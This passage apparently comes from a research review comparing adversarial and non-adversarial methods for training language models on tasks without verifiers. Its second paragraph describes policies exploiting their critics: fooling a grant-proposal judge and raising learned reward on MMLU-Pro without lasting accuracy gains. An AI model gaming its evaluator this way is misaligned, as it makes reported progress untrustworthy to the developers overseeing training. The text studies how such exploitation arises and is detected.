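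Adversarial methods also require tuning. RARO gives the critic half the weight in the loss on Countdown, two thirds on poetry and eight ninths on DeepMath. Small changes to the tie rewards had little effect, and DeepMath accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0%. The input to the critic can matter more. When VARL's discriminator was given whole stories, it relied on their length, and the policy's stories grew longer and shorter during training. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable, but someone had to decide what the summaries should contain.

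The hardest problem to detect is a policy exploiting its critic. RARO's rewards oscillated on poetry, and RAL's judge on grant proposals repeatedly lost and regained accuracy as the policy found new ways to fool it. In R-AIRL's runs on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects, the learned reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy. This was detectable because MMLU-Pro has known correct answers. On a task without a verifier, developers would need people or an independent judge to check samples throughout training.

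The non-adversarial methods avoid these problems but have stricter data requirements. SFT and IQ-Learn need demonstrations that include the reasoning, except on tasks that require little of it, such as those involving molecular formulas. Rewards based on the reference answer's probability work without written reasoning, but they suit short answers with few acceptable alternatives. If such answers also have a standard form, RLVR is a simpler option, because a program can compare them with the reference. The case for adversarial training is clearest when good answers are long and varied and nobody recorded the reasoning. So far, the evidence for it on such tasks comes mainly from poems and scientific abstracts, where the tests measure preference or resemblance, not correctness.
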